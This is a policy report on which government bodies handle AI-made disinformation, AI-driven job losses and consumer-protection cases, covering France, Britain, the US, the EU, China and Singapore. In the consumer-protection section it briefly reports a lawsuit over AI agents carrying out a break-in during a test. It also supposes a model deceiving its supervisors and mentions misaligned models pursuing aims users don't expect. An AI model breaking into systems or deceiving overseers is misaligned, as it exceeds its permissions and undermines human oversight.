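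The security agencies are better placed to handle secret model tests and suspicious orders, and the health agencies to handle laboratories and outbreaks. The White House seems to be trying to combine the two. In August 2026, Politico reported on a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health department official. The office's director, Cairncross, was already helping to run CAISI, which may explain the unusual choice of a cybersecurity office for a biological risk.

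## Who handles AI-made disinformation?

Most false statements are legal, and so is using AI to write them, whereas making a biological weapon is a crime almost everywhere. A government that wants to act against disinformation therefore has to decide whether to target the foreign state behind a message, the fake accounts that spread it, the platform that carries it, or the falsehood itself, and a different agency would handle each.

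Few of these agencies' mandates mention AI. Most of the agencies dealt with false content before chatbots could write it, and a fake newspaper article usually breaks the same rules whether a person or a model wrote it. AI mainly makes false content cheaper to produce. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) cites a New York Times report that state-linked groups in Iran and China, and a private Israeli firm, have begun running influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI systems.

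### Four homes for one problem

| Body | Legal basis | What it acts against | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense or security** | | | |
| VIGINUM, France | Decree of July 2021 | Foreign digital interference | Monitors public posts; names the culprits |
| Psychological Defence Agency, Sweden | Government ordinance; open since 2022 | Foreign influence campaigns aimed at Sweden | Analysis, warnings, training |
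| **Foreign ministry** | | | |
| European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service | Request from EU leaders in 2015 | Foreign manipulation of information, most of it legal | Exposure, alerts to member states, proposals for sanctions |
| Rapid Response Mechanism, Canada | G7 commitment of 2018; no statute of its own | Disinformation backed by foreign states | Monitoring, public statements, diplomatic protests |
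| **Communications regulator** | | | |
| Ofcom, Britain | Online Safety Act 2023 | Platforms that fail to deal with illegal content, including foreign interference | Demands for information; fines up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act 2022 | Very large platforms that fail to reduce risks to elections and public debate | Investigations; fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
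| **Content authority** | | | |
| Cyberspace Administration, China | Cybersecurity Law; labeling rules of 2025 | False information that disrupts economic or social order; unlabeled AI content | Removal orders, account closures, penalties for services |
| POFMA Office, Singapore | Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 | False statements of fact, when a minister finds that acting is in the public interest | Correction notices, removal, blocking |

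VIGINUM is part of the French prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security. Its decree sets four conditions for foreign digital interference: a foreign state or group is involved, the content is plainly false or misleading, the spread is artificial or automated and on a large scale, and the operation threatens the nation's fundamental interests. In practice the agency concentrates on how a message spreads. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, has said that it acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or similar deception, and doesn't rule on whether individual claims are true. That is slightly at odds with the decree's second condition, but it keeps the agency out of most political arguments. In May 2025 VIGINUM published an analysis of 77 operations by the Russian network Storm-1516, some of which used AI-altered video.

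Sweden's agency works in a similar way but puts more effort into preparing the public. In 2023 it tracked a false story that the Swedish state supported burning the Quran. Russian state media helped spread the story in Arabic. The agency could warn people and explain what Swedish law allowed, but it couldn't make anyone take the story down.

Diplomats can put pressure on the state responsible. After researchers exposed a Russian operation that copied the websites of European newspapers, EU governments sanctioned seven people and five organizations in July 2023. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, can propose sanctions like these, but the member states must all agree to them. In October 2023 Canada's foreign ministry announced that a network linked to China had posted thousands of comments on the social media pages of members of Parliament. It said the same campaign had probably used deepfake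 videos of a Canada-based critic of the Chinese government. The ministry told the platforms, which removed much of the activity.

The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in December 2024, days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid claims of a covert online campaign. The Commission asked whether TikTok had managed the risks from its recommendation system and political advertising, and it did not have to show who ran the campaign. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because the blue check mark, which anyone could buy, misled users about who was behind an account. Officials did not have to decide whether a particular post was true in either case.

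In Singapore, a minister decides whether a post is false and needs a correction. In November 2019 the government ordered Facebook to attach a notice to a post by an editor in Australia who had refused to correct it. In the notice, Facebook said it was legally required to tell users that the government considered the post false. The post stayed up. An author can appeal to the minister and then to the High Court, but the correction normally has to appear first. China's Cyberspace Administration works on a much larger scale. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing 960,000 posts, too many for outsiders to check.

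### Foreign actors or platforms?

Security bodies look for foreign actors partly because the law usually limits how far they may watch their own citizens. Their tools also suit foreign targets, since they can trace an operation to an intelligence service, and their governments can then impose sanctions or expel diplomats. A regulator can fine the company that carried an operation's messages but not Russian military intelligence, so it studies how the company recommends posts and removes fake accounts.

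A British case shows how disinformation can fall outside both remits. About 1,300 accounts run from Iran posed as Scottish nationalists, using photographs of handsome young men in kilts. All of them disappeared when Iran's internet went down. When they returned, some posted about Iran's supreme leader for a while before going back to Scottish independence.

Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, spent months asking who was responsible for dealing with AI-made disinformation. *Disinformation diplomacy* (Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), the transcript of an April 2026 hearing, records the answers. Two ministers had told her it was the technology ministry's job. Kanishka Narayan, then the minister for AI and online safety, explained that the Home Office was responsible for the criminal offense of foreign interference, while Ofcom made sure platforms dealt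 with such content online. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, had already written to Thornberry that the offense's three conditions were "a high bar".

Narayan disagreed, because a platform needs only reasonable grounds to infer foreign interference, not proof. But it needs those grounds for all three conditions: deceptive or otherwise prohibited conduct, an intention to interfere in something such as British politics, and a link to a foreign power. The third is the hardest for a platform, which can see that accounts are fake without knowing who pays for them. An intelligence service may know, but it has no duty to gather evidence for Ofcom. So Dawes seems closer to the truth about how the law works in practice. Narayan could not give Thornberry an example of foreign interference that a platform had taken down under the act. An official with him said that platforms publish some examples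 and that Ofcom had to judge whether they were doing enough.

A security agency that looks for foreign interference can miss disinformation that starts at home. In the summer of 2026, disinformation and calls to action spread after footage of a stabbing in Belfast appeared online, and violence followed. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that Elon Musk and the activist Tommy Robinson, both well-known public figures rather than fake accounts, amplified this material. Press reports also linked the riots to foreign agitation, so an agency on the French model, which covers only foreign interference, could have investigated part of the campaign while ignoring some of its most influential participants. The paper quotes an official review that found the division between domestic and foreign work "almost completely irrelevant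 in dealing with this problem".

Ofcom would also have struggled with Belfast, because Parliament decided that the Online Safety Act should not make platforms remove content that is harmful to adults but legal. The European Commission has broader powers, because the Digital Services Act covers risks to public debate even when the content is lawful. But its cases take months or years, so they end long after a riot or an election is over.

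The ministry above a regulator can also have conflicting goals. RUSI argues that Britain's technology ministry was supposed to confront the same companies it had to attract investment from, and that it often put investment first. That is a good reason to separate the two jobs. But Ofcom is independent and answers to Parliament, so a minister's reluctance explains only part of its slow enforcement.

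### Labels for AI-made content

Most laws apply the same way whether or not AI made the content, and labeling rules are the main exception. China has the most detailed labeling rules. Since September 2025, AI services there have had to put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when a post is AI-made or suspected to be. The Cyberspace Administration issued the rules with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

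The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI output so that software can recognize it, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Those duties were due to start in August 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires labels. Singapore went further for elections in 2024 by banning realistic AI-made content that shows candidates saying or doing things they never said or did. Britain has no general labeling duty, but its government has been looking at technical options through a Deepfake Detection Challenge and a planned AI Labelling Taskforce, according to a written answer published by the UK Parliament. The United States has no federal rule, though several states have their own.

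Labels work best when people are willing to follow the rules. Someone running a covert campaign can remove the label or use a freely available model that doesn't add one. Labels also don't show whether content is accurate, since an AI-made chart can be correct and a real photograph can have a false caption. Britain's Electoral Commission tried out deepfake-detection software in 2026, but RUSI argues that detecting a fake achieves little if nobody can get it removed or explain it to the public. China has an agency that can do both, but it can remove true statements just as easily.

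### How the United States withdrew

In 2024 the US State Department, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each had a team working on foreign disinformation. By the end of August 2025 the Trump administration had closed or cut all four teams.

On January 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14149, on "ending federal censorship". On February 5 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In a memo quoted by CyberScoop (2025), she wrote that this would free resources for more pressing priorities and "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion".

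Then, in February, the Department of Homeland Security put on leave at least eight people at CISA, its cybersecurity agency, who worked or had worked on false claims about elections, sources told CyberScoop. CISA also stopped funding a center that shared threat information with state and local election offices. Its acting director wanted the agency to work only on cyber and physical security, according to a memo described by CBS News. In a March 4 letter, CISA (2025) told a member of Congress that it had finished a first review of its election work and was taking action against employees. In April, Trump ordered another review, covering everything CISA had done in six years (White House, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*). Krebs had led the agency during the 2020 election.

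CISA used to help election officials watch social media for false claims, which sometimes led to requests that companies remove posts. This practice angered the agency's critics most, and Votebeat (2025) reports that CISA had already stepped back from it after a critical congressional report in 2023. The order made that change permanent and extended it to the staff.

Congress let the mandate of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire in December 2024, before Trump took office, and the department moved the center's work to a smaller office with a new name. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office on April 16, 2025, accusing it of censorship and of wasting money, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025),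 Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the old center "an un-American assault on free speech."

The last of these offices was the Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that other parts of her office would absorb the center's main functions. Her office said in a fact sheet that other intelligence staff already did the same work and that the previous administration had used the center to justify suppressing speech. It estimated that the change would save at least $7 million a year. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* reports that the law authorizing the center barred Gabbard from formally closing it before 2028. Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, told The Journal that she was ending it "in all but name".

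The fact sheet's main example of censorship is from October 2020. It says that shortly before Twitter removed a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, the center's predecessor had coordinated with Twitter and other companies on how to respond. If officials did press companies to suppress a true story, that was a serious abuse. But Trump was president then, so the episode isn't evidence of what "the previous administration" did with the center. The fact sheet also says only that the relationship "may have been used" against Americans.

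The change also reached technical standards. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose text is in AGORA, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. It also recommended, in the same passage, that CAISI test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, so the administration was still willing to have an agency measure false statements when they reflected a rival government's views. That September, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as American models did.

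These teams had different missions, ministers and levels of secrecy, and a statute forbade closing one of them. These supposed protections mattered little once the president and his appointees had decided that the work itself was censorship. Foreign governments were still spreading disinformation, and Britain was soon planning to do more about it, so political leadership explains the American withdrawal far better than the choice of agency or the risk does.

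### Who acts now, and the 2026 midterms

Gabbard says the National Intelligence Council and the government's counterintelligence center still watch for foreign influence. The Justice Department can still prosecute foreign agents, though Bondi's memo told prosecutors to focus on conduct that resembles traditional spying. Since 2024, the Federal Communications Commission has treated robocalls with AI-made voices as illegal unless the recipient has consented. The Federal Election Commission said the same year that its existing rule against fraudulently impersonating a candidate covers AI, but it declined to write a new one. More than 20 states restrict deepfakes in election campaigns. No one in the federal government is responsible for coordinating this work and telling voters about it.

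Telling the public about foreign disinformation matters most just before a vote. In October 2024, a video spread that seemed to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. About a day later, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly announced that Russians had made it. Just Security credits this kind of openness with helping both parties debunk the video quickly.

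The midterms of November 3, 2026, were the first national elections after all three had closed or cut the teams involved. State and local officials, platforms and private researchers had to do more of the detection themselves, without the center that used to pass them federal warnings. It is too early to know how much foreign states tried to interfere. A 2018 executive order by Trump gives the intelligence director 45 days after an election to assess foreign interference, in this case until December 18, but doesn't require the director to publish the assessment. A lack of reported interference would be poor evidence that the old teams were unnecessary, because those teams would have done the reporting.

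### Where Britain's team went

Britain's main operational unit for countering disinformation is the National Security Online Information Team, formerly the Counter Disinformation Unit. It looks for false content that threatens national security or public safety, including AI-made content and deepfakes, and reports posts that break platforms' own rules to the platforms, which decide what to do. When a member of Parliament asked about the team's statutory basis in October 2025, Narayan described its work but did not name a law (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Online Information Team*, 2025).

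The team belonged to the technology ministry until Andy Burnham abolished the ministry in July 2026. It is now most likely in the culture department, where it began. According to the Cabinet Office fact sheet, responsibility for "online safety, mis- and disinformation" moves there, and *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2026) lists "information resilience and online harms" among that department's new duties. But the fact sheet doesn't name the team, and the team's secret work on foreign states is an odd fit for a department that covers museums and sport.

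The online team may soon move. On September 22 Burnham told the United Nations that he would create a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. The Cabinet Office is leading the early work. The Foreign Affairs Committee had recommended a single center in March, after looking at the French and Swedish agencies. Burnham has not said whether the online team will join the new center.

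His center would also go further than VIGINUM, which has no explicit mandate to disrupt anything. Britain has imposed sanctions, seized web domains and used military hacking against Islamic State propaganda, but those powers belong to several bodies. Sophie Williams-Dunning, who co-wrote the RUSI article, told Martin that one of the center's first tasks would be to find a way to make the foreign interference offense usable.

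### Should a government do this at all?

The civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch opposes laws against misinformation altogether. Its *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) warns that they would endanger free speech and be "open to political exploitation". A government would often be judging claims about itself, and it can be wrong. It may also get a lawful post removed just by asking, because a platform has reasons to please the government that regulates it. No judge sees the request, and the post's author may never learn of it.

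Governments may not keep promises to monitor only foreign disinformation. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, gives the example of the 77th Brigade, a British army unit for information warfare. The government had promised that the brigade's pandemic work was about foreign activity, but the army also monitored posts by people in Britain. Burnham's defense secretary, Wes Streeting, says the government has no interest in "policing domestic political dissent", but Hurfurt points out that an earlier government gave much the same assurance.

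Nina Jankowicz, who led a disinformation board at the Department of Homeland Security that collapsed within months in 2022, replies that there is no evidence for the charge against the new center. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (2026), she notes that Burnham stressed helping people resist manipulation, not taking posts down. But she faults him for leaving "disrupt" undefined and for choosing far-right narratives as his example, which invited opponents to see the center as a weapon against them. Just Security defends the American intelligence center by replying that the center published what foreign states were doing, including Iran's efforts to damage Trump, and never told citizens what to believe.

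The objection is strong against private requests to remove lawful posts but much weaker against public attribution. When VIGINUM names a Russian network, anyone can examine the evidence, nobody loses the right to speak, and an outside committee on ethics and science follows the agency's work. According to Parallel Parliament, the British team has a rule against referring posts by journalists and politicians, but the rule doesn't protect other people, who are less able to complain.

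The team could answer much of the criticism by publishing what it refers. Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025) records a minister saying in March 2025 that the team had referred 180 pieces of content to platforms in 2024. Thirteen months later Narayan refused to give the Foreign Affairs Committee the equivalent figure for the past year, saying it might help hostile actors judge the team's capacity. They would probably have learned nothing from it that they hadn't already learned from the 2024 figure. Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government’s rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* describes how an earlier minister turned down regular reports to Parliament for similar reasons.

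Singapore's law gives ministers far more power over speech, but its government is more open on this point. It publishes each correction order with its reasons, so citizens can at least see which posts a minister objected to and argue about them. Williams-Dunning hopes that Burnham's center will become an agency accountable to Parliament rather than another unit in the Cabinet Office.

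## Who handles job losses and other labor disruption?

Labor ministries and statistics offices handle most of AI's effects on jobs, using programs that governments built for recessions, factory closures and foreign competition. These agencies usually get involved after employers have started using AI. A developer would not need permission from any of the bodies in this table to release a new model that could do most of a junior accountant's work.

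| | Who measures the effects | Who pays for benefits and retraining | What can slow or shape AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bureau of Labor Statistics; Census Bureau | Labor Department, mostly through the states | Notice of mass layoffs; union contracts |
| Britain | Office for National Statistics; AI and the Future of Work Unit | Department for Work and Pensions | Consultation before large redundancies |
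| European Union | Eurostat; national statistics offices | National governments, with help from funds that the Commission's employment directorate manages | Works councils in some countries; AI Act rules on hiring tools |
| China | National Bureau of Statistics | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security; local governments | Limits on dismissal; national employment policy |
| Singapore | Ministry of Manpower | Manpower and education ministries | Notice of layoffs |

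Britain's technology ministry announced a cross-government AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to track AI's effect on jobs. Six months later, Andy Burnham abolished the ministry. Most of the money for helping workers was already with the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs job centers and benefits and has also been responsible for adult skills since September 2025.

The European Union has a fund that is fairly well suited to job losses caused by AI. It originally helped people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, and since 2021 it has also covered large layoffs that result from automation. Governments can normally apply only after at least 200 people have lost their jobs, so the fund does little for graduates who can't find a first job. Singapore's government gets earlier and more detailed information about layoffs, because any employer with ten or more staff must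 report every layoff to the Ministry of Manpower, even of one person.

### The American research hub

Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis would study AI's effects using data they already collected. According to the text in AGORA, a new AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department would publish regular analyses and plan for small or large effects on jobs. The department would also use whatever discretionary money it could to retrain people who lost their jobs to AI.

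Nine months later, in April 2026, the hub had still not opened. An official said that month that the Department of Labor hoped to unveil it in "the coming months", with data that companies had never shared before (FedScoop, 2026). The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page describes a research lab that will combine public and private data on jobs, skills and productivity.

Keith Sonderling of the Labor Department said in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) that by August the department had signed agreements with "a lot of these tech companies". He argued that technology companies and other very large businesses have the data and will feel the greatest effects. They probably know the most about their own plans, but such agreements are usually voluntary, and a company that expects to cut thousands of jobs has reason to be selective about what it shares.

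Fewer people and businesses are answering surveys from the department's statistics bureau, which makes its estimates less precise. In August 2025 Trump fired the bureau's commissioner hours after a weak jobs report and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures. The firing could make her successors more cautious about announcing that AI is destroying jobs, especially under an administration that wants companies to adopt AI faster.

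However, the bureau publishes on a fixed calendar, so people would notice a missing report. When China's statistics bureau stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3%, newspapers around the world covered the decision. China resumed publication five months later, using a new method that excluded students. CAISI has no fixed calendar, which made it easier to stop publishing its research.

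### Bills to count AI layoffs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department for a public report, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). They would also have to report new hires, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). Three House members introduced their own version on June 19, 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

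Another proposal, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, combines layoff disclosure with better forecasting. It also covers ways to give researchers secure access to individual records at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* identifies six bills on the subject in the year to March 2026 and examines whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. A company that hired too many people might blame AI because that sounds modern, while one that did replace staff with AI might call it restructuring. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first months.

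Anonymous surveys may get franker answers. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, cites surveys in which about 6% of the businesses that used AI said they had cut jobs because of it. In the later survey, 12% of all businesses used AI, so about seven in every thousand businesses reported such cuts. The surveys did not measure how many workers those businesses had let go.

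Counting layoffs would also miss people whom employers never hired. The Senate bill tries to address this by having companies report how many positions they left unfilled because of AI. This number is even harder to determine than the number of layoffs due to AI, because a manager who doesn't advertise a job may never record why.

### Can anyone slow AI down at work?

Layoff-notice laws can delay job losses a little. In the United States, employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The Labor Department doesn't enforce this rule, so workers have to sue employers who break it. American unions can negotiate limits on AI, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023, but only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union.

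Works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a company, have more influence in parts of Europe. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had begun using them before it had finished consulting its works council. German employers need their works council's consent to use technology that can monitor employees. But in 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a council block the use of ChatGPT, partly because employees used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did. In both countries a council's power depends on how the employer introduces a tool, and neither council could have kept a tool off the market.

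The EU's AI Act classifies software that helps employers hire, promote, monitor or dismiss people as high-risk. Employers must tell workers before using it on them. The main duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027. These duties are meant to prevent unfair or unexplained decisions, so a company could replace its whole recruitment department with a fair, well-documented AI system and still comply.

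China comes closest to making employment a condition of AI policy. In an August 2025 plan, its cabinet, the State Council, told officials to assess the risks that uses of AI pose to jobs and to steer innovation toward uses that create them. That December, Beijing's labor authorities publicized a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company could not dismiss a map-data worker just because AI had taken over the work. But in the same plan, the State Council also called for very widespread use of AI by 2027. The human resources ministry was not among the seven bodies that issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, so it has no formal role in deciding which chatbots reach the public.

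These exceptions all apply to an employer's use of AI. This division of work is partly sensible, because one company can use a model to replace staff while another uses the same model to help them, and a pre-release tester could not tell which would happen. But it may also leave labor officials little time to prepare. None of the reported members of the Super Intelligence Force comes from the Labor Department.

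### The dispute about young workers

In 2026 economists disagreed about whether AI was already making it harder for young people to find work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll services company. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

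The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread job losses.

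Mehdi and Frenette found no such divergence in Canada. They used Statistics Canada's Labour Force Survey, a monthly household survey, to compare November 2022 with December 2025. Employment of people aged 15 to 29 grew by roughly 5%, and the differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI were not statistically significant. A newer study by the agency also found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

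The American and Canadian results conflict less than they appear to. Mehdi and Frenette's youngest group runs from 15 to 29, so it could easily mask a fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in a few occupations. They did find that the number of coding professionals under 30 had stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. Canada also had a surge of immigration and a trade dispute with the United States during those years.

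The ADP figures may exaggerate the American gap. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and job titles were missing for roughly 30% of it, though filling them in made little difference. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and accounting for education shrinks it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the data cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

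Remote work is the main rival explanation. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million hiring records and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, and once Lambert and Schindler separated the two, most of the apparent effect of AI disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, partly with Lambert and Schindler's data, and still found a gap. The cause is still in dispute, but there is fairly good evidence that young Americans in exposed jobs have fallen behind.

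Which agency measures labor disruption can affect what the public hears. The Bank of Canada used the same household survey as Mehdi and Frenette, but looked at how easily unemployed people found work. It found that since 2019, people in highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find a job than people in less exposed ones, while both groups lost or left their jobs at about the same rate. A statistics agency that tracks total employment can accurately report little change even when a central bank that focuses on unemployment accurately reports a problem.

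### Who could get better data?

The US Census Bureau is well placed to settle part of the dispute. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that employers already send wage records to the states every quarter, and the states pass them to the bureau. These records cover far more workers than ADP's. However, most states don't ask employers for each worker's occupation, so researchers can compare industries but can't distinguish a bank's programmers from its security guards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the Census records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

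Adding job titles to the wage records would do more to settle the question than another agreement with a technology company. The Labor Department oversees the state unemployment insurance systems that collect the records, so it is the natural agency to ask for the change, though Congress would probably have to require it and help the states pay. The Commerce Department's Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI. Linking the survey to the wage records would show whether firms that adopt AI then hire fewer young people, but it would not prove that AI was the cause, because those firms may differ from others in other ways.

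Statistics Canada has already improved its data by adding questions about AI to its March 2026 household survey. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9% of workers had used generative AI in their job or business during the previous year, ranging from 16.3% in hotels and restaurants to 65.6% in professional and technical services. Researchers can now study people who use AI instead of relying on estimates of what it could do. But the figures cover only people with work, so they don't show who would have had a job without AI.

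ADP's records are more detailed than the official ones and have been very useful, but a private company can withdraw its data or change what it shares, and a government that relied on ADP's records would have no right to keep receiving them. The Federal Reserve is also looking for faster sources, through a task force that its chairman, Kevin Warsh, set up in the summer of 2026.

### Does labor disruption need its own AI agency?

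There is a good case against a separate program for workers who lose their jobs to AI. They need money, advice and perhaps training, just like people who lose their jobs in a recession. The United States had a separate program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade until Congress let it lapse in 2022. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade was responsible, while people who lost their jobs to a new machine usually got only the ordinary benefits. An AI version would require officials to decide what caused each layoff, which economists with millions of payroll records have not managed to do.

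But ordinary programs may act too late or help the wrong people. American unemployment insurance normally requires a record of recent work, so a graduate who can't find a first job doesn't qualify. If the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, many of the people affected won't qualify either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2025) notes that some economists expect modest near-term effects, while several leading AI developers and other economists warn of large ones within one to five years. A government that waits for the official figures could have very little time to expand its programs.

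This is a better argument for putting someone in charge of measurement and planning than for creating separate AI benefits. Governments could help young people who can't find work, whatever the reason, and direct extra training money to the places most at risk. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work that identifies which groups and places are most exposed to AI and which would find it easiest to adapt. The Labor Department could use these estimates without deciding why any particular person was out of work. It would plan even better if the people who test new models told it which kinds of work those models could do.

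## What do consumer-protection bodies and courts take on?

Consumer-protection agencies, data-protection authorities and state attorneys general enforce laws that apply to nearly every business. Their mandates rarely mention AI, but these general laws let them open a case about a new technology without waiting for a legislature. In November 2026, California's attorney general took OpenAI to court over a break-in that the company's AI agents had carried out during a test.

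### What a general law can reach

Deception is the simplest ground for a case. Under US federal law, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. For example, Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the tool was 53% accurate in a test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could compare the two numbers without understanding how the tool worked.

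A practice can also be unfair when nobody has made a false claim. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone is hurt. But it still needs a practice, a consumer and a probable harm, and some AI risks lack one of these. For example, an accountant who loses a job to a chatbot is harmed as a worker rather than as a consumer.

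It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product under product law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with physical goods, but courts have begun to go further. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app, in a case that a mother brought after her son's suicide. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general made a similar argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI, brought under the state's general law on unfair practices and under common law, the rules that judges have developed from case to case. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims and describes the two for product liability as the most consequential. In the European Union the question is nearly settled, because a revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on sale after December 9, 2026.

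A data-protection authority can act if a company collected personal data without a proper legal basis or failed to tell people where the data was going, even when no one has been injured. But it can only fix problems that involve personal data.

### Two countries restrict DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot app in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission asked how the company handled users' data, and DeepSeek conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On February 15, DeepSeek followed the commission's recommendation and stopped offering the app to new users in South Korea. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and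 the app returned on April 28.

Italy's data-protection authority acted faster and more strictly. It questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. Two days after asking its questions, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

Neither authority assessed whether the model was safe. South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still download the model's weights and run them on their own machines. Even if DeepSeek's model had been deceiving the people who supervised it, the same changes to the privacy policy would have returned the app to South Korea's app stores.

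### The FTC changes direction

Most of the FTC's early AI cases under its present chairman, Andrew Ferguson, including the Workado case, concerned exaggerated advertising. Earlier, as a commissioner, Ferguson had voted to act against DoNotPay, which advertised its "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one. Under him, the agency also began a broader inquiry into companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. On September 11, 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots and limit children's use of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The FTC can demand such information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

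Three months later the agency canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, because the AI Action Plan required it to reconsider old orders that might hold back innovation.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI. Under the proposal, a developer probably deceives its customers if it steers a model's answers toward aims they don't expect without clearly telling them. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion article, objects that the agency identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that the US Constitution protects such steering as editing. The first objection is strong, since a deception case normally starts with a misleading claim. The second is less certain, because the judge in the Character.AI case declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's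 output was protected speech. The proposal is about deliberate steering by developers, rather than misaligned models, which also pursue aims their users don't expect.

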